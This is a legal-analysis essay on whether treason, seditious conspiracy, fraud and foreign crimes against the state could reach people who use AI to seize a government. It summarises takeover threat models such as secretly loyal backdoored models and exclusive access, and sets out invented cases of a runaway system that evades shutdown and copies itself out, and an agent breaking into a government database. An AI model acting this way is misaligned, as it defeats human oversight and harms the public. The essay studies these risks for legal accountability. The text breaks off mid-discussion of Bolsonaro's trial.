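# Legal accountability for AI systems that could take control from governments

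## Losing control of a government, and what the law could do about it

Several people who build or study the most capable AI systems have warned that such a system could overpower a government, either on its own or under someone's command. It is unclear whether building one breaks the law. The older crimes against the state, such as treason and seditious conspiracy, concern people who make war on a government or agree to use force against it. A company that trains a powerful model and sells it does neither on its face, even if someone could later use the model against a government.

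Some of the plainest warnings come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". It also warned that systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Securities law requires a company to disclose such risks to potential investors, but does not require it to stop developing the technology.

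Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that existing legal and constitutional protections are "not fully equipped" to counter the use of AI as a tool of autocracy. He named companies as well as governments among those who might use AI to seize power. The essay is advocacy, released alongside a legislative proposal from Anthropic, but it is unusual for a company to argue this about its own industry.

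Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He is worried about who filters what people read. Lawyers who share his view of takeover risk still have reason to consider how the law should address a few people holding that power.

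### What control of a government consists of

Control of a government consists of several powers: making law, enforcing it, commanding armed force, collecting revenue, and running the systems on which daily life depends, such as payments, public records and emergency communications. A government can lose some of these powers and keep others. For example, a parliament may go on passing statutes after the tax office has lost the means to collect tax. A private company can also acquire several of these powers over time. *Techno-oligarchy*, a column in Daily Sabah, recounts how the East India Company began as a trading business and came to keep an army, wage wars, collect taxes and govern territory.

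All five powers have so far needed many people. *These Parchment Barriers* centres on this dependence. Its author, Dean Ball, leads a team at OpenAI that studies the concentration of power, but writes there in his own name. He argues that political power has always rested on the labour of soldiers and police who carry out orders, officials who staff the bureaucracy, and workers whose taxes pay for both. Any of these groups can withhold its cooperation. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres instead of wages would make rulers much less dependent on that cooperation, and the public could lose its say even while elections continued as before.

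If Ball is right, constitutional law has relied on officials to refuse unlawful orders more than its texts show. When every clerk and sergeant refuses such an order, it never reaches a judge. Without clerks and sergeants to refuse, the courts would have to stop unlawful orders alone, which they have rarely had to do.

### How control could shift

People might use AI to take control of a government, a system might act without instruction, or public agencies might lawfully come to depend on systems they cannot direct.

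A seizure of power happens when a person or small group takes over a government's functions by unlawful means. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, explains in detail how AI could help. It starts from a premise close to Ball's, that a plotter today has to win over other people, and describes three ways AI could remove that need.

- *Singular loyalty.* Leaders replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which prevails when they conflict.
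- *Secret loyalty.* Someone builds into an AI system a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. A chief executive whose AI workforce trains the next generation of models could have the loyalty planted there. Each generation would then pass it to its successor, until copies reached the armed forces.
- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials keep for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

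With one or more of these, a plotter could seize power in several ways. He could give orders to military systems whose command structure gives one person too much authority, or exploit a loyalty to him hidden in them. He could hack other people's autonomous weapons, many of which might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them. He could build a private force in automated factories. He would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. A head of state could also act without robots, using superior strategy, surveillance and selective enforcement of existing laws to dismantle the checks on his office from inside. This is difficult for the law to address because many of the steps may be legal individually.

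Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depend on AI capabilities much more advanced than those available then, and that the two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies deploying AI widely. Researchers had already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. Much therefore depends on whether detection keeps up as AI advances. Auditors might find nothing if they have weaker AI than the company they audit or lack access to its training data.

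*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the threat growing and has the means to stop it. The figures are gut estimates, partly run through a simple model, and are too rough to rely on. The reasoning behind the ranking is more useful, and it suggests that rules aimed only at companies would miss most of the problem.

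In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives the reason to doubt that ranking. The leading companies are now a few months apart. If AI systems come to do AI research, the same few months could mean an enormous difference in capability, and a government might have nothing that works against the leading company's systems. The disagreement is therefore largely about speed, because a state can restrain a company that outgrows it slowly.

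Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised, and they cannot promptly stop it. This can happen without any person plotting to take power. Cotra describes a world in which every army relies on AI for protection against every other army's AI. If developers trained all these systems in similar ways, and the training rewarded undermining human control, the American and Chinese systems might cooperate to disempower both governments. This scenario has no precedent on anything like its scale, but in 2026 AI agents (systems that are given a goal and tools and choose their own steps) broke into outside companies' computers during tests. Forethought points out that a human plot could also lead to loss of control, because a plotter might seize power by relying on a system that only appears loyal, and then lose power to it.

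A government that lawfully comes to depend on a company may lose control without any single dramatic event. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that states are weakening themselves through their own purchases. He cites a 2021 statement by the technology chief of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". Cotra describes an extreme case in which the police and armed forces rely wholly on one company because only the company's own AI can defend against its AI.

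Present dependence on AI looks milder. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States Department of War, after falling out with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The department could leave, but about three months after the public break, up to a third of the work may still have been running on Anthropic's models, even though the department was a rich customer with several rival suppliers to choose from.

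### Five invented cases

The following cases are fictional. Each includes the facts on which a lawyer's answer would probably turn.

The head of a frontier AI developer has the company's AI systems train a secret loyalty to him into its next model, and no employee knows. Ministries, banks and the armed forces buy the model after it passes every test. Two years later, on his order and without a shot fired, the model locks officials out of their communications, halts government payments and grounds military aircraft, and he announces that he is in charge.

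The runaway system comes from a developer whose safety staff warned management twice, in writing, that the model had evaded shutdown in testing. Management released it anyway to meet a launch date. Some months later, although no one told it to or wanted it to, the system copies itself to outside servers and disables tax collection, court records and emergency dispatch across several states.

THE TRESPASSING AGENT starts with a builder who asks an AI agent to find out why the government has not issued his permits. The agent finds a password in an old file, enters the government's database and alters several hundred records. This clears his permits and corrupts other people's. The builder learns of this from the police, and the agent's developer has never heard of him.

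The head of a national government orders his staff to freeze the bank accounts of opposition politicians and remove their supporters from the electoral roll. The staff refuse because both acts are unlawful. He then gives the same orders to AI systems that have replaced some of those staff, and the systems carry them out overnight.

In the dependent agency scenario, a government agency pays benefits and collects taxes. Over ten years, under valid contracts, it hands more and more of its decisions to a vendor's AI system and lets go of the employees who knew how to make them. Eventually it can no longer explain or reverse a decision, and when the legislature changes the benefit rules, the change takes effect only if the vendor chooses to implement it. If the agency switched the system off, all its payments would stop.

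### What legal accountability does

Legal accountability can deter people from causing harm, condemn them publicly when they do, make them compensate the victims, and restrain them from continuing. Some of these aims suit the loss of a government better than others. Compensation does not suit the case of THE COMPANY HEAD well, because money cannot restore a constitution, and deterrence is weak against a man who expects to appoint the judges. Restraint can come early, through an injunction, an arrest or an order to shut a system down. None of the four works directly on software in the way it works on people. Veitch observes that sanctions do not motivate an algorithm. Any deterrent therefore has to reach somebody who trains, releases, buys or commands the system.

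Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The guilty act is the prohibited conduct, so daydreaming about stealing a bicycle is not a crime. The guilty mind is the mental state that must accompany the act, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk). A diner who takes a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is her own, lacks the guilty mind required for theft.

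Attribution and strict liability can also make a party responsible when it did nothing wrong itself. Attribution is the legal rule by which one party's act or mental state counts as another's. If a bakery's driver dents a parked car on his delivery round, the bakery must pay for the repair, even though its owner wasn't there. Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. If a sealed bottle of lemonade bursts because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer must pay the injured customer in most American states, however carefully it ran the plant.

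AI tends to separate the guilty act from the guilty mind. In THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM, software did the damage and managers ignored the warnings. To connect the act with the state of mind, a court would have to treat the software's release as the guilty act or apply a rule of attribution. Strict liability would remove the need to prove anyone's state of mind, but it mostly leads to fines or damages.

### Three kinds of gap

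An accountability gap is a harm for which the law cannot hold any person, company or system responsible, although it could hold someone responsible if a human had done the same thing. These gaps have different causes and need different remedies.

Sometimes no rule covers the conduct. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself. A ministry clerk who took money to secretly serve someone else would be committing a crime, but an executive who trains the same loyalty into software may not have committed one until somebody uses it. THE DEPENDENT AGENCY looks similar but does not quite meet the definition, because nobody would be liable if the agency had surrendered its work to human consultants either. The law permits a government to lose control in this way, and AI makes it easier.

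Veitch makes a much stronger claim about missing rules. He thinks the operations of autonomous AI show "a-legality", meaning that they are neither legal nor illegal because legal categories cannot be applied to them. He suggests that applying the criminal law to them is like reading a statute to a horse. But for centuries courts have made owners pay for what their animals do. Veitch would reply that these systems are slipping beyond their makers' control too. That may prove true of some future system. In each of the five cases, though, a human being still trained, released, instructed or bought the system, and the law has categories for all of those people.

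In other cases a rule exists but nobody can prove that anyone broke it. Breaking into a government database and altering its records is a crime when a human does it knowingly. In THE TRESPASSING AGENT, neither the builder nor the developer knew, and courts do not recognise software as capable of the knowledge the crime requires. Secrecy also makes proof harder. Veitch, drawing on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, describes how trade-secret law and investigative privileges shield the systems that companies supply to governments. Companies also have an incentive to discourage staff from writing things down, because doing so would make the company harder to convict. In THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM, the prosecution's best evidence is a pair of written warnings.

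Finally, a rule may go unenforced even when it applies and there is ample proof that it was broken. THE OFFICIAL has plainly broken the law, but the prosecutors work for him. Nemitz complains that large technology companies move easily across borders, while the agencies that police them are small, short of money and confined to their own territory. THE COMPANY HEAD's case involves a different gap at each stage. When he plants the loyalty, there may be no offence to charge. While it lies hidden, there is no evidence. Once he has used it, the crime is obvious, but the police cannot reach their own dispatch system. Better drafting could deal with the first stage, and inspections or a duty to keep records might help with the second. By the third, only rules that someone had already enforced would help.

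## Treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy in United States law

Federal law contains four main crimes against the government: treason, rebellion or insurrection, seditious conspiracy, and advocating the government's overthrow. Prosecutors also use conspiracy to defraud the United States against people who obstruct the government's work by dishonest means. Most of these crimes involve force, and both conspiracy offences require at least two people. Capable AI might let someone take over a government without force or human accomplices.

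The wording and penalties in the first three rows below come from govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text of the federal criminal code.

| Offence and section | Conduct | People needed | Force | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treason (2381) | Levying war on the United States, or adhering to its enemies and giving them aid and comfort | One defendant, but levying war takes a gathering of people | For levying war | Death |
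| Rebellion or insurrection (2383) | Inciting, starting, assisting or joining one | One defendant, but probably a group uprising | Probably | 10 years |
| Seditious conspiracy (2384) | Agreeing to overthrow the government, wage war on it, oppose its authority, obstruct its laws or seize its property | Two | Yes | 20 years |
| Advocating overthrow (2385) | Urging or teaching the violent overthrow of a federal or state government | One | Only as the thing urged | 20 years |
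| Conspiracy to defraud (371) | Agreeing to obstruct a government function dishonestly, followed by a step towards doing it | Two | No | 5 years |

### Treason

Article III, section 3 of the Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. The Framers knew how far English law had expanded the crime, and Justia's *Treason* explains that they meant to prevent Congress from extending it. Congress therefore could not classify planting a secret loyalty in an AI system as treason, though it could make that a crime under another name. The federal treason statute also requires that the offender owe allegiance to the United States, as citizens do everywhere and foreigners do while they live in the country.

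The leading case on levying war, Ex parte Bollman (1807), concerned two associates of Aaron Burr, a former vice president whom the government accused of plotting to break off the western territories. Chief Justice John Marshall limited the phrase to actually waging war, which excluded enlisting men and making plans, according to Justia's *Levying War*. Joseph Story, a later justice, restated the rule in *Definition of Treason*. Nobody is a traitor until people actually assemble to carry out a treasonable purpose by force, but once they do, everyone in the plot is a traitor, however small his part and however far away he is.

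Burr was absent when his men gathered on an island in the Ohio River. The Constitution Society's *Hurst's Law of Treason* recounts how Marshall required two witnesses to testify that Burr had arranged the gathering. Because the operation was secret, no such witnesses could be found, and Burr went free.

The company head assembled nobody, so on a literal reading of Bollman he did not levy war. A prosecutor could reply that in 1807 nobody could wage war without gathering people, that Marshall looked for a gathering to tell a war from a mere plan, and that a man who grounds an air force has gone beyond planning. This argument would be strong if the model had turned armed drones on soldiers, but it is weaker when nobody fires a shot, and the Framers' wish for a narrow crime favours the defendant.

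"Enemies" means foreign powers or groups in open hostilities with the United States. Neither a domestic company nor a runaway AI system qualifies. Secretly helping a foreign country that is not at war with the United States may be another crime, but it is not treason. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who conspired to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, stood trial for espionage. Justia's *Doubtful State of the Law of Treason Today* notes that their appeal court refused to apply treason's special rules of proof to that separate offence.

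A treason conviction requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act, meaning an outward step towards the crime. In Cramer v. United States (1945), federal agents saw Anthony Cramer eat and drink in New York with two German saboteurs but did not hear their conversation. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It required proof that he intended to side with the enemy and harm the United States, and it came close to requiring that the act the witnesses saw be treasonable on its face, according to the Heritage Foundation. The Court relaxed that standard in Haupt v. United States (1947). It upheld the conviction of a saboteur's father who had sheltered his son and helped him get a car and a job in a factory that made bombsights. Witnesses had to establish the acts of help, but other evidence could show the father's intent.

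An AI-enabled plot could leave excellent evidence and still fail the two-witness test for treason. Suppose the company head typed his order alone. A server log would record it reliably, but a log is not a witness. Millions of people would later hear him announce that he was in charge, but only after the act that disabled the government. Prosecutors seldom charge treason, and the National Constitution Center counts only one person indicted for it since 1954.

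Anyone who owes allegiance to the United States and conceals a treason they know of commits misprision of treason, a lesser crime that carries up to seven years in prison. The duty to report begins only once someone has committed treason, so an engineer who discovered the hidden loyalty before anyone used it would have no duty under this statute to tell anyone.

### Insurrection and advocating overthrow

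Section 2383 looks more promising because it has no two-witness rule and applies to "whoever" incites, sets on foot, assists or engages in a rebellion or insurrection against the authority or laws of the United States. Congress did not define insurrection. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court, deciding whether Donald Trump could appear on the state's ballot, described it as a public use or threat of force by a group acting together. The United States Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 on other grounds. If federal judges adopted a similar definition, a prosecutor would again have to show force by a group, but could put just one person on trial.

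Section 2385 punishes anyone who knowingly or wilfully advocates, advises or teaches the overthrow of the government by force or violence. Congress passed it in 1940, and prosecutors later used it against leaders of the Communist Party. In Yates v. United States (1957) the Supreme Court limited the section to urging people to act, rather than to believe something. None of the five invented cases involves such advocacy, and THE COMPANY HEAD's plan depended on telling nobody.

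### Seditious conspiracy and the January 6 cases

Congress made seditious conspiracy a crime about a hundred days after the Civil War began. According to the legal news site Law & Crime, Senator Lyman Trumbull, one of the bill's sponsors, said it was for people who conspired to commit offences "not analogous to treason". A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove there was a war or produce two witnesses to the same act.

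The crime is complete when two or more people agree on one of the listed aims. Judge Amit Mehta presided over the trials of the Oath Keepers, a far-right group. His *Final jury instructions* (2022) required the government to prove that there was a "meeting of the minds" on an unlawful objective, and that each defendant joined knowingly and intended to achieve it. The agreement could be unspoken, and the plan did not have to succeed.

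Keppler, in *Breathing New Life Into an Old Statute*, describes long periods in which prosecutors rarely charged anyone with seditious conspiracy. In the four decades to 2022, the Justice Department brought roughly half a dozen such cases, with mixed results, according to WNYC's *Oath Keepers face seditious conspiracy charges*. In 1995 a New York jury convicted Omar Abdel Rahman and his followers, whom prosecutors had accused of conspiring to wage "a war of urban terrorism", in the words of the Federal Judicial Center's text of the jury instructions. But in 2012 a Michigan judge acquitted members of the Hutaree militia of seditious conspiracy because their talk of fighting the police did not prove an agreement to oppose federal authority by force.

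The largest modern test of these laws followed the attack of January 6, 2021, when a crowd broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election. The attack injured more than 140 police officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge dismisses Jan. 6 seditious conspiracy charges against Oath Keepers* (2026). The Oath Keepers had stored guns at a hotel outside Washington and exchanged encrypted messages about using violence to stop the certification. About ten of them entered the building in military gear. Their founder, Stewart Rhodes, stayed outside, according to ABC News' *Judge criticizes the Justice Department as he dismisses Jan. 6 seditious conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors played a recording of Rhodes saying after the attack, "We should have brought rifles", as KIOS's *Trump administration moves to erase Jan. 6 riot convictions for seditious conspiracy*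 (2026) reports.

The defence argued that nobody had planned to storm the Capitol. According to VOA, prosecutors answered that they did not have to prove such a plan, because the crime was agreeing to oppose the transfer of power by any means necessary, including force. Jurors considered each defendant separately. They convicted six Oath Keepers of seditious conspiracy and acquitted others of that charge, including Kenneth Harrelson and Jessica Watkins, but convicted them of lesser ones. Another jury convicted four leaders of the Proud Boys, a second far-right group, of seditious conspiracy and acquitted their co-defendant Dominic Pezzola of that charge (Tekin, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses January 6 case against Proud Boys*). Rhodes was sentenced to 18 years and Enrique Tarrio, the Proud Boys' former chairman, to 22, the longest sentence in any January 6 case.

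Of the ten people whom juries convicted of seditious conspiracy, nine no longer have a conviction and Tarrio has a pardon. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump pardoned more than 1,500 rioters, including Tarrio. He commuted the sentences of 14 others, which freed them but left their convictions in place (Rabinowitz, 2026, *Justice Department moves to dismiss Proud Boys and Oath Keepers’ seditious conspiracy*). In April 2026 the Justice Department asked the courts to erase the convictions of twelve of them, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in May. Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the Proud Boys' charges in July (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Judge tosses remnants of Proud Boys seditious conspiracy case*), and Mehta dismissed the Oath Keepers' on August 4.

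Both judges held that they had to grant the prosecutors' request. Mehta noted that the government had not claimed that the charges were legally deficient or the evidence insufficient, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His 2022 ruling in *United States v. Rhodes* that the indictment described a crime can therefore still guide other judges, but it does not bind them. The appeals ended before a higher court could rule on how the statute applies.

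Much of the evidence that convicted Rhodes consisted of messages in which one person tried to recruit others into a plan. A plotter who used AI systems instead of people would have no reason to send such messages, so prosecutors would lack that kind of evidence.

### Whether disabling a government by software is force

Every aim listed in section 2384 involves force or war, but Congress defined neither term. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in Baldwin v. Franks (1887), which arose after a mob drove Chinese workers out of a California town, in breach of a treaty. The Court held that breaking federal law violently was not enough, because the conspirators had to direct their force at the government's own exercise of authority. Mehta gave his jury a version of that rule, instructing them that "[a]n agreement to merely violate the law is not sufficient," as quoted by Law & Crime.

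The company head easily meets this part of the test because he targeted only the government. It is much less clear that he used force. Congress was thinking of armed men when it passed the statute in 1861, and courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A broad reading of "force" would also turn much ordinary hacking into seditious conspiracy. For example, two people who agreed to knock a tax agency's website offline for an afternoon could face up to twenty years in prison.

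But the Supreme Court has held under other criminal statutes that force can be indirect. In United States v. Castleman (2014), it reasoned that a poisoner uses force by using poison to cause physical harm, even if he sprinkles it gently. In Delligatti v. United States (2025), it held that a person who knowingly causes injury or death uses physical force even if he does so by failing to act. If judges applied this reasoning to section 2384, software that crashed an aircraft, or deliberately disabled emergency dispatch so that people died, could count as force, though software that only locked officials out of their accounts probably would not.

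The plan matters as much as the outcome. The Oath Keepers' guns never left the hotel, but they helped prove what the defendants had agreed to do. If two people planned to quietly take over a government's computers and have the armed forces' drones fire on anyone who tried to retake the computers, they would have agreed to use force even if everyone surrendered. A bloodless takeover can therefore fall within the statute. The hardest plot to prosecute is one that never included violence because the plotters did not expect to need it.

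### Whether one person and an AI system can conspire

The requirement of "two or more persons" is a bigger obstacle. Federal law counts companies as persons as well as human beings, but no statute includes software. In *United States v. Abdel Rahman*, the trial judge, Mukasey (1995), included an instruction headed "Agreement with Government Agent Not Sufficient". An undercover agent only pretends to agree, so a defendant who plots with nobody else has not conspired with anyone. Similarly, an AI agent may reply that it agrees and then carry out every step, but courts do not recognise it as having the intent that would make its reply an agreement. Even a thousand copies of it would not count as a second conspirator.

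The company cannot easily count as the second conspirator either. In United States v. Stevens (1990), a federal appeals court held that a man who owned and ran a company alone could not conspire with it, because only one human mind was involved. THE COMPANY HEAD's case differs because his company presumably has shareholders and a board, but the reasoning in Stevens still favours him because no one else at the company knew of the plan.

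Legislatures had good reason to punish agreements, because groups are more dangerous than individuals. But Forethought warns that AI could let plotters act without other people. If it does, conspiracy law will still apply to plotters who need an accomplice, but not to the more powerful ones who can act alone.

The result would have been different if even one engineer had learned what the training was for and helped with it. The plotter and the engineer could then have been guilty of seditious conspiracy as soon as they agreed, provided that the plan involved force. This gives a plotter a reason to automate the last few jobs that would require telling someone else about the plan.

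### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

Section 371 covers agreements to commit any federal offence and agreements to defraud the United States. Early in the January 6 investigation, prosecutors charged nine Oath Keepers under the first provision with conspiring to obstruct the certification of the vote. Lawfare calls this charge "more conventional" than sedition.

The fraud branch is more relevant here. The Supreme Court held in Haas v. Henkel (1910) that it includes conspiracies to impair or obstruct any lawful function of the government, even when the government loses no money. In Hammerschmidt v. United States (1924), the Court added that the conspirators must use deceit or other dishonest means. The defendants had handed out leaflets urging men not to register for the draft, and the Court overturned their convictions because they had defied the government openly. In 2018 prosecutors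 charged a Russian company with the offence, alleging that it hid its role in online political campaigns so that American election and foreign-agent regulators could not do their jobs. A judge allowed the charge to proceed, but the Justice Department later dropped it.

Section 371 fits a secret loyalty better than any other crime in this group. THE COMPANY HEAD sold ministries a model that he knew would obey him over them. If he had conspired with one accomplice, he would have been guilty once either of them took a step towards the deception, perhaps years before he gave his order, and prosecutors would not have had to prove any use of force. Five years is a light penalty for what he did, but an early arrest would have stopped him before he gave the order. If he acted alone, section 371 would not apply. He might still face ordinary fraud charges for the sales, because the Supreme Court held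 in Kousisis v. United States (2025) that a contractor can commit fraud by lying to win a contract even if it does not intend to cause the customer financial loss. For either charge, prosecutors would first have to discover the loyalty.

### The argument that AI developers would be acquitted

Some people who worry that AI could overpower governments have asked whether its developers are already committing treason or sedition. An argument that courts would acquit them runs as follows:

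1. Developers and their staff may say that they are building systems powerful enough to displace a government, because the First Amendment protects such talk unless it incites imminent lawless action.
2. A treason conviction requires two witnesses or a confession in open court, and judges would read so dangerous a charge narrowly.
3. Seditious conspiracy requires a clear agreement, which courts may not construct by piling one inference on another. A takeover by AI is too speculative to support one.
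4. Developers would therefore escape conviction, and governments need new rules if they want to stay in control.

The speech premise rests on two Supreme Court cases. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), a Ku Klux Klan leader spoke at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court overturned his conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), police were clearing a street when an antiwar protester said that the crowd would take it later. The Court overturned his conviction too, because he had at most urged illegal action at some indefinite time. An executive who predicts that AI will one day become more powerful than governments is further from incitement than either man, and usually isn't urging anyone to act.

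Brandenburg and Hess protect advocacy, which probably rules out charging developers under section 2385, the ban on advocating the government's overthrow, for what they say. That protection does not extend to training a hidden loyalty into a model or ordering it to shut down the treasury, because neither act is advocacy. (Whether computer code is itself speech is a separate question, which matters most for licensing.) Protected remarks can also become evidence. Judge Mehta told the Oath Keepers jury that it could not convict anyone for offensive speech, but could use a defendant's statements to judge his motive, intent or knowledge. A company's warning to investors that its models might resist shutdown could help to prove that it was aware of a risk, though it would not prove that the company wanted to overthrow a government.

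The premise about proof is true only of treason. A jury can convict someone of any of the other four offences on ordinary evidence, including circumstantial evidence, if it is persuaded beyond reasonable doubt. A treason case against a typical developer would fail regardless of the witness rule, because a company that trains and sells a general-purpose model has not levied war or joined an enemy.

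The premise about agreement is the most important, though its reasoning needs correcting. The warning against piling up inferences comes from Direct Sales Co. v. United States (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conspiracy conviction. A drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have used, and had encouraged him to buy more. The Court contrasted this with United States v. Falcone (1940), in which sellers of sugar and yeast had not joined a conspiracy merely by supplying illegal distillers. A developer that sells a model to the public resembles the sugar sellers, but one that kept supplying and assisting a customer after learning that he meant to seize power would be closer to the drug company.

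Speculative technology is no defense either, because conspiracy law punishes plans before they succeed. Two executives who agreed to overthrow the government by force with next year's model could be guilty even if the model turned out to be useless. Developers are safe today because, so far as anyone has shown, they have agreed to build and sell AI systems, not to use force against the government. PBS's *What is the rare sedition charge at center of Jan. 6 insurrection* similarly explains that prosecutors must show a conspiracy to use force, not just advocacy of it.

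The conclusion therefore holds for a company that builds dangerous AI and hopes it will do no harm. It does not cover people who build or use AI to take power. Their liability depends on whether force is involved, whether they have accomplices, and what can be proved.

### THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM and THE OFFICIAL

The managers in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM agreed to release the model, but their object was to meet a launch date. A prosecutor might rely on Mehta's instruction that jurors may infer that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. The managers knew that the model had evaded shutdown in tests, but they would hardly have thought it probable that tax collection would collapse in several states. Even recklessness about that risk would not be enough, because seditious conspiracy requires a purpose. Treason and insurrection fit no better. Section 371 could apply only if the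 managers had also agreed to deceive the government, for example by hiding the two written warnings from a federal agency that had asked about safety. Wider rules of criminal responsibility determine whether anyone can be guilty through a system that nobody instructed.

Charging THE OFFICIAL raises a different difficulty if he is an American president, because these crimes mostly concern people who attack the government's authority, and he is exercising it. Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump over the 2020 election, wrote in his January 2025 report that he knew of no insurrection charge against anyone for acting within the government to keep power. He did not charge Trump with insurrection, and relied on section 371 among other statutes. THE OFFICIAL could also claim that he froze his opponents' accounts to protect the country. During the Oath Keepers trial, David Sklansky,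 a former federal prosecutor, said that people who believe they are helping to protect the government may lack the guilty mind required for seditious conspiracy, according to Stanford Law School.

The president's easier defence is that his staff refused, so he agreed with nobody and neither conspiracy offence applies, whatever he believed. An aide who knowingly gave the AI systems access to the bank records and the electoral roll would be the second person a conspiracy requires. Leaving aside presidential immunity and pardons, prosecutors could then consider section 371, but they would still have to prove deceit. If the president signed the orders in his own name and the systems truthfully recorded what they did, he broke the law openly, which is not fraud under Hammerschmidt.

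## Crimes against the state in other countries

Britain, Germany, Brazil and South Korea define their main crimes against the state by war, force, violence or an uprising, much as the United States does. Germany and Britain also punish sabotage committed without force, although the British offence applies only to people who act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one.

The first row below follows the British government's text of the *Treason Felony Act 1848*. The German rows follow the translation of the Criminal Code published by the legal database juris.

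| Offence | Means required | Can one person commit it? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: treason felony (1848 Act, section 3) | Levying war, for some aims; none stated for deposing the monarch | Yes, on the wording | Life |
| UK: sabotage (National Security Act 2023, section 12) | Damage to an asset, with a link to a foreign power | Yes | Life |
| Germany: high treason (section 81) | Force or threat of force | Yes, on the wording | Life |
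| Germany: anti-constitutional sabotage (section 88) | "Acts of interference" | Yes, expressly | 5 years |
| Brazil: abolishing the democratic state (article 359-L) | Violence or serious threat | Yes, on the wording | 8 years, plus the penalty for the violence |
| Brazil: coup d'état (article 359-M) | Violence or serious threat | Yes, on the wording | 12 years, plus the penalty for the violence |
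| South Korea: insurrection (article 87) | An uprising | Probably not | Death, for a leader |

### British and German wording

A person acting alone can break the Treason Felony Act. It punishes anyone who reveals, in print or by an overt act, an intention to depose the monarch, to levy war in order either to force a change of policy or to "intimidate or overawe" Parliament, or to stir up a foreign invasion. What the company head did resembles overawing Parliament, but the Act would
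cover it only if he intended to do it by levying war, a phrase English judges have applied to armed risings and riotous crowds. Deposing the monarch is the only aim for which the Act specifies no means, so he might be guilty if he abolished the monarchy along with the government, but innocent if he took over the ministries and left the King on the throne.

The sabotage offence in the National Security Act 2023 fits software much better because "damage" there includes a temporary loss of access, so locking officials out of their communications would count. But Parliament wrote the Act with hostile states in mind. Prosecutors must show that the defendant acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one, and the company head acted for himself.

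High treason in Germany means using force or the threat of force to undermine the country's existence or change its constitutional order. Preparing a specific plan to do so is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. German judges have sometimes read "force" to include more than physical attack. In 1983 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of a man who had led protests against a new runway at Frankfurt airport. He had been convicted of coercing a constitutional body, a related offence that also requires force or a threat of it. The court held that force against other people or property is enough only if the pressure could make a responsible government give in to spare the community serious harm.

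Halting every government payment might create that much pressure. But it is doubtful whether this would count as force, because in 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that criminal courts had interpreted "force" too broadly by applying it to protesters who merely sat in a road.

Section 88 comes closest to the company head's case. It covers anyone, expressly including a person acting alone, who intentionally stops certain public services from working and thereby supports activities against the state's security or constitutional principles. The services include telecommunications with public functions and agencies that mainly serve public safety. The company head's order would probably break this law, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Attempting the crime is also an offence, but under German law an attempt begins only with a step that leads directly to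 the crime. Training the hidden loyalty two years earlier probably would not count as an attempt.

### The trials of Bolsonaro and Yoon

Articles 359-L and 359-M of Brazil's Criminal Code punish attempts to abolish the democratic state or depose the legitimate government. The attempt itself is the offence, so prosecutors can act without waiting for a coup to succeed, when there might be no court left to hear the case. On September 11, 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court voted four to one to convict former president Jair Bolsonaro of both offences and of leading an armed criminal organisation. After losing the 2022 election, he had met with the heads of the armed forces to discuss a draft decree to overturn the result. The majority also linked him to a plan to murder the president-elect and to the crowd that ransacked government buildings on January 8, 2023.

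The majority treated threats against the courts, the murder plan and the riot as parts of one attempt, and did not require Bolsonaro to have committed violence himself. Justice Luiz Fux, who dissented, thought prosecutors had proved at most discussion and preparation, which the two articles do not punish.

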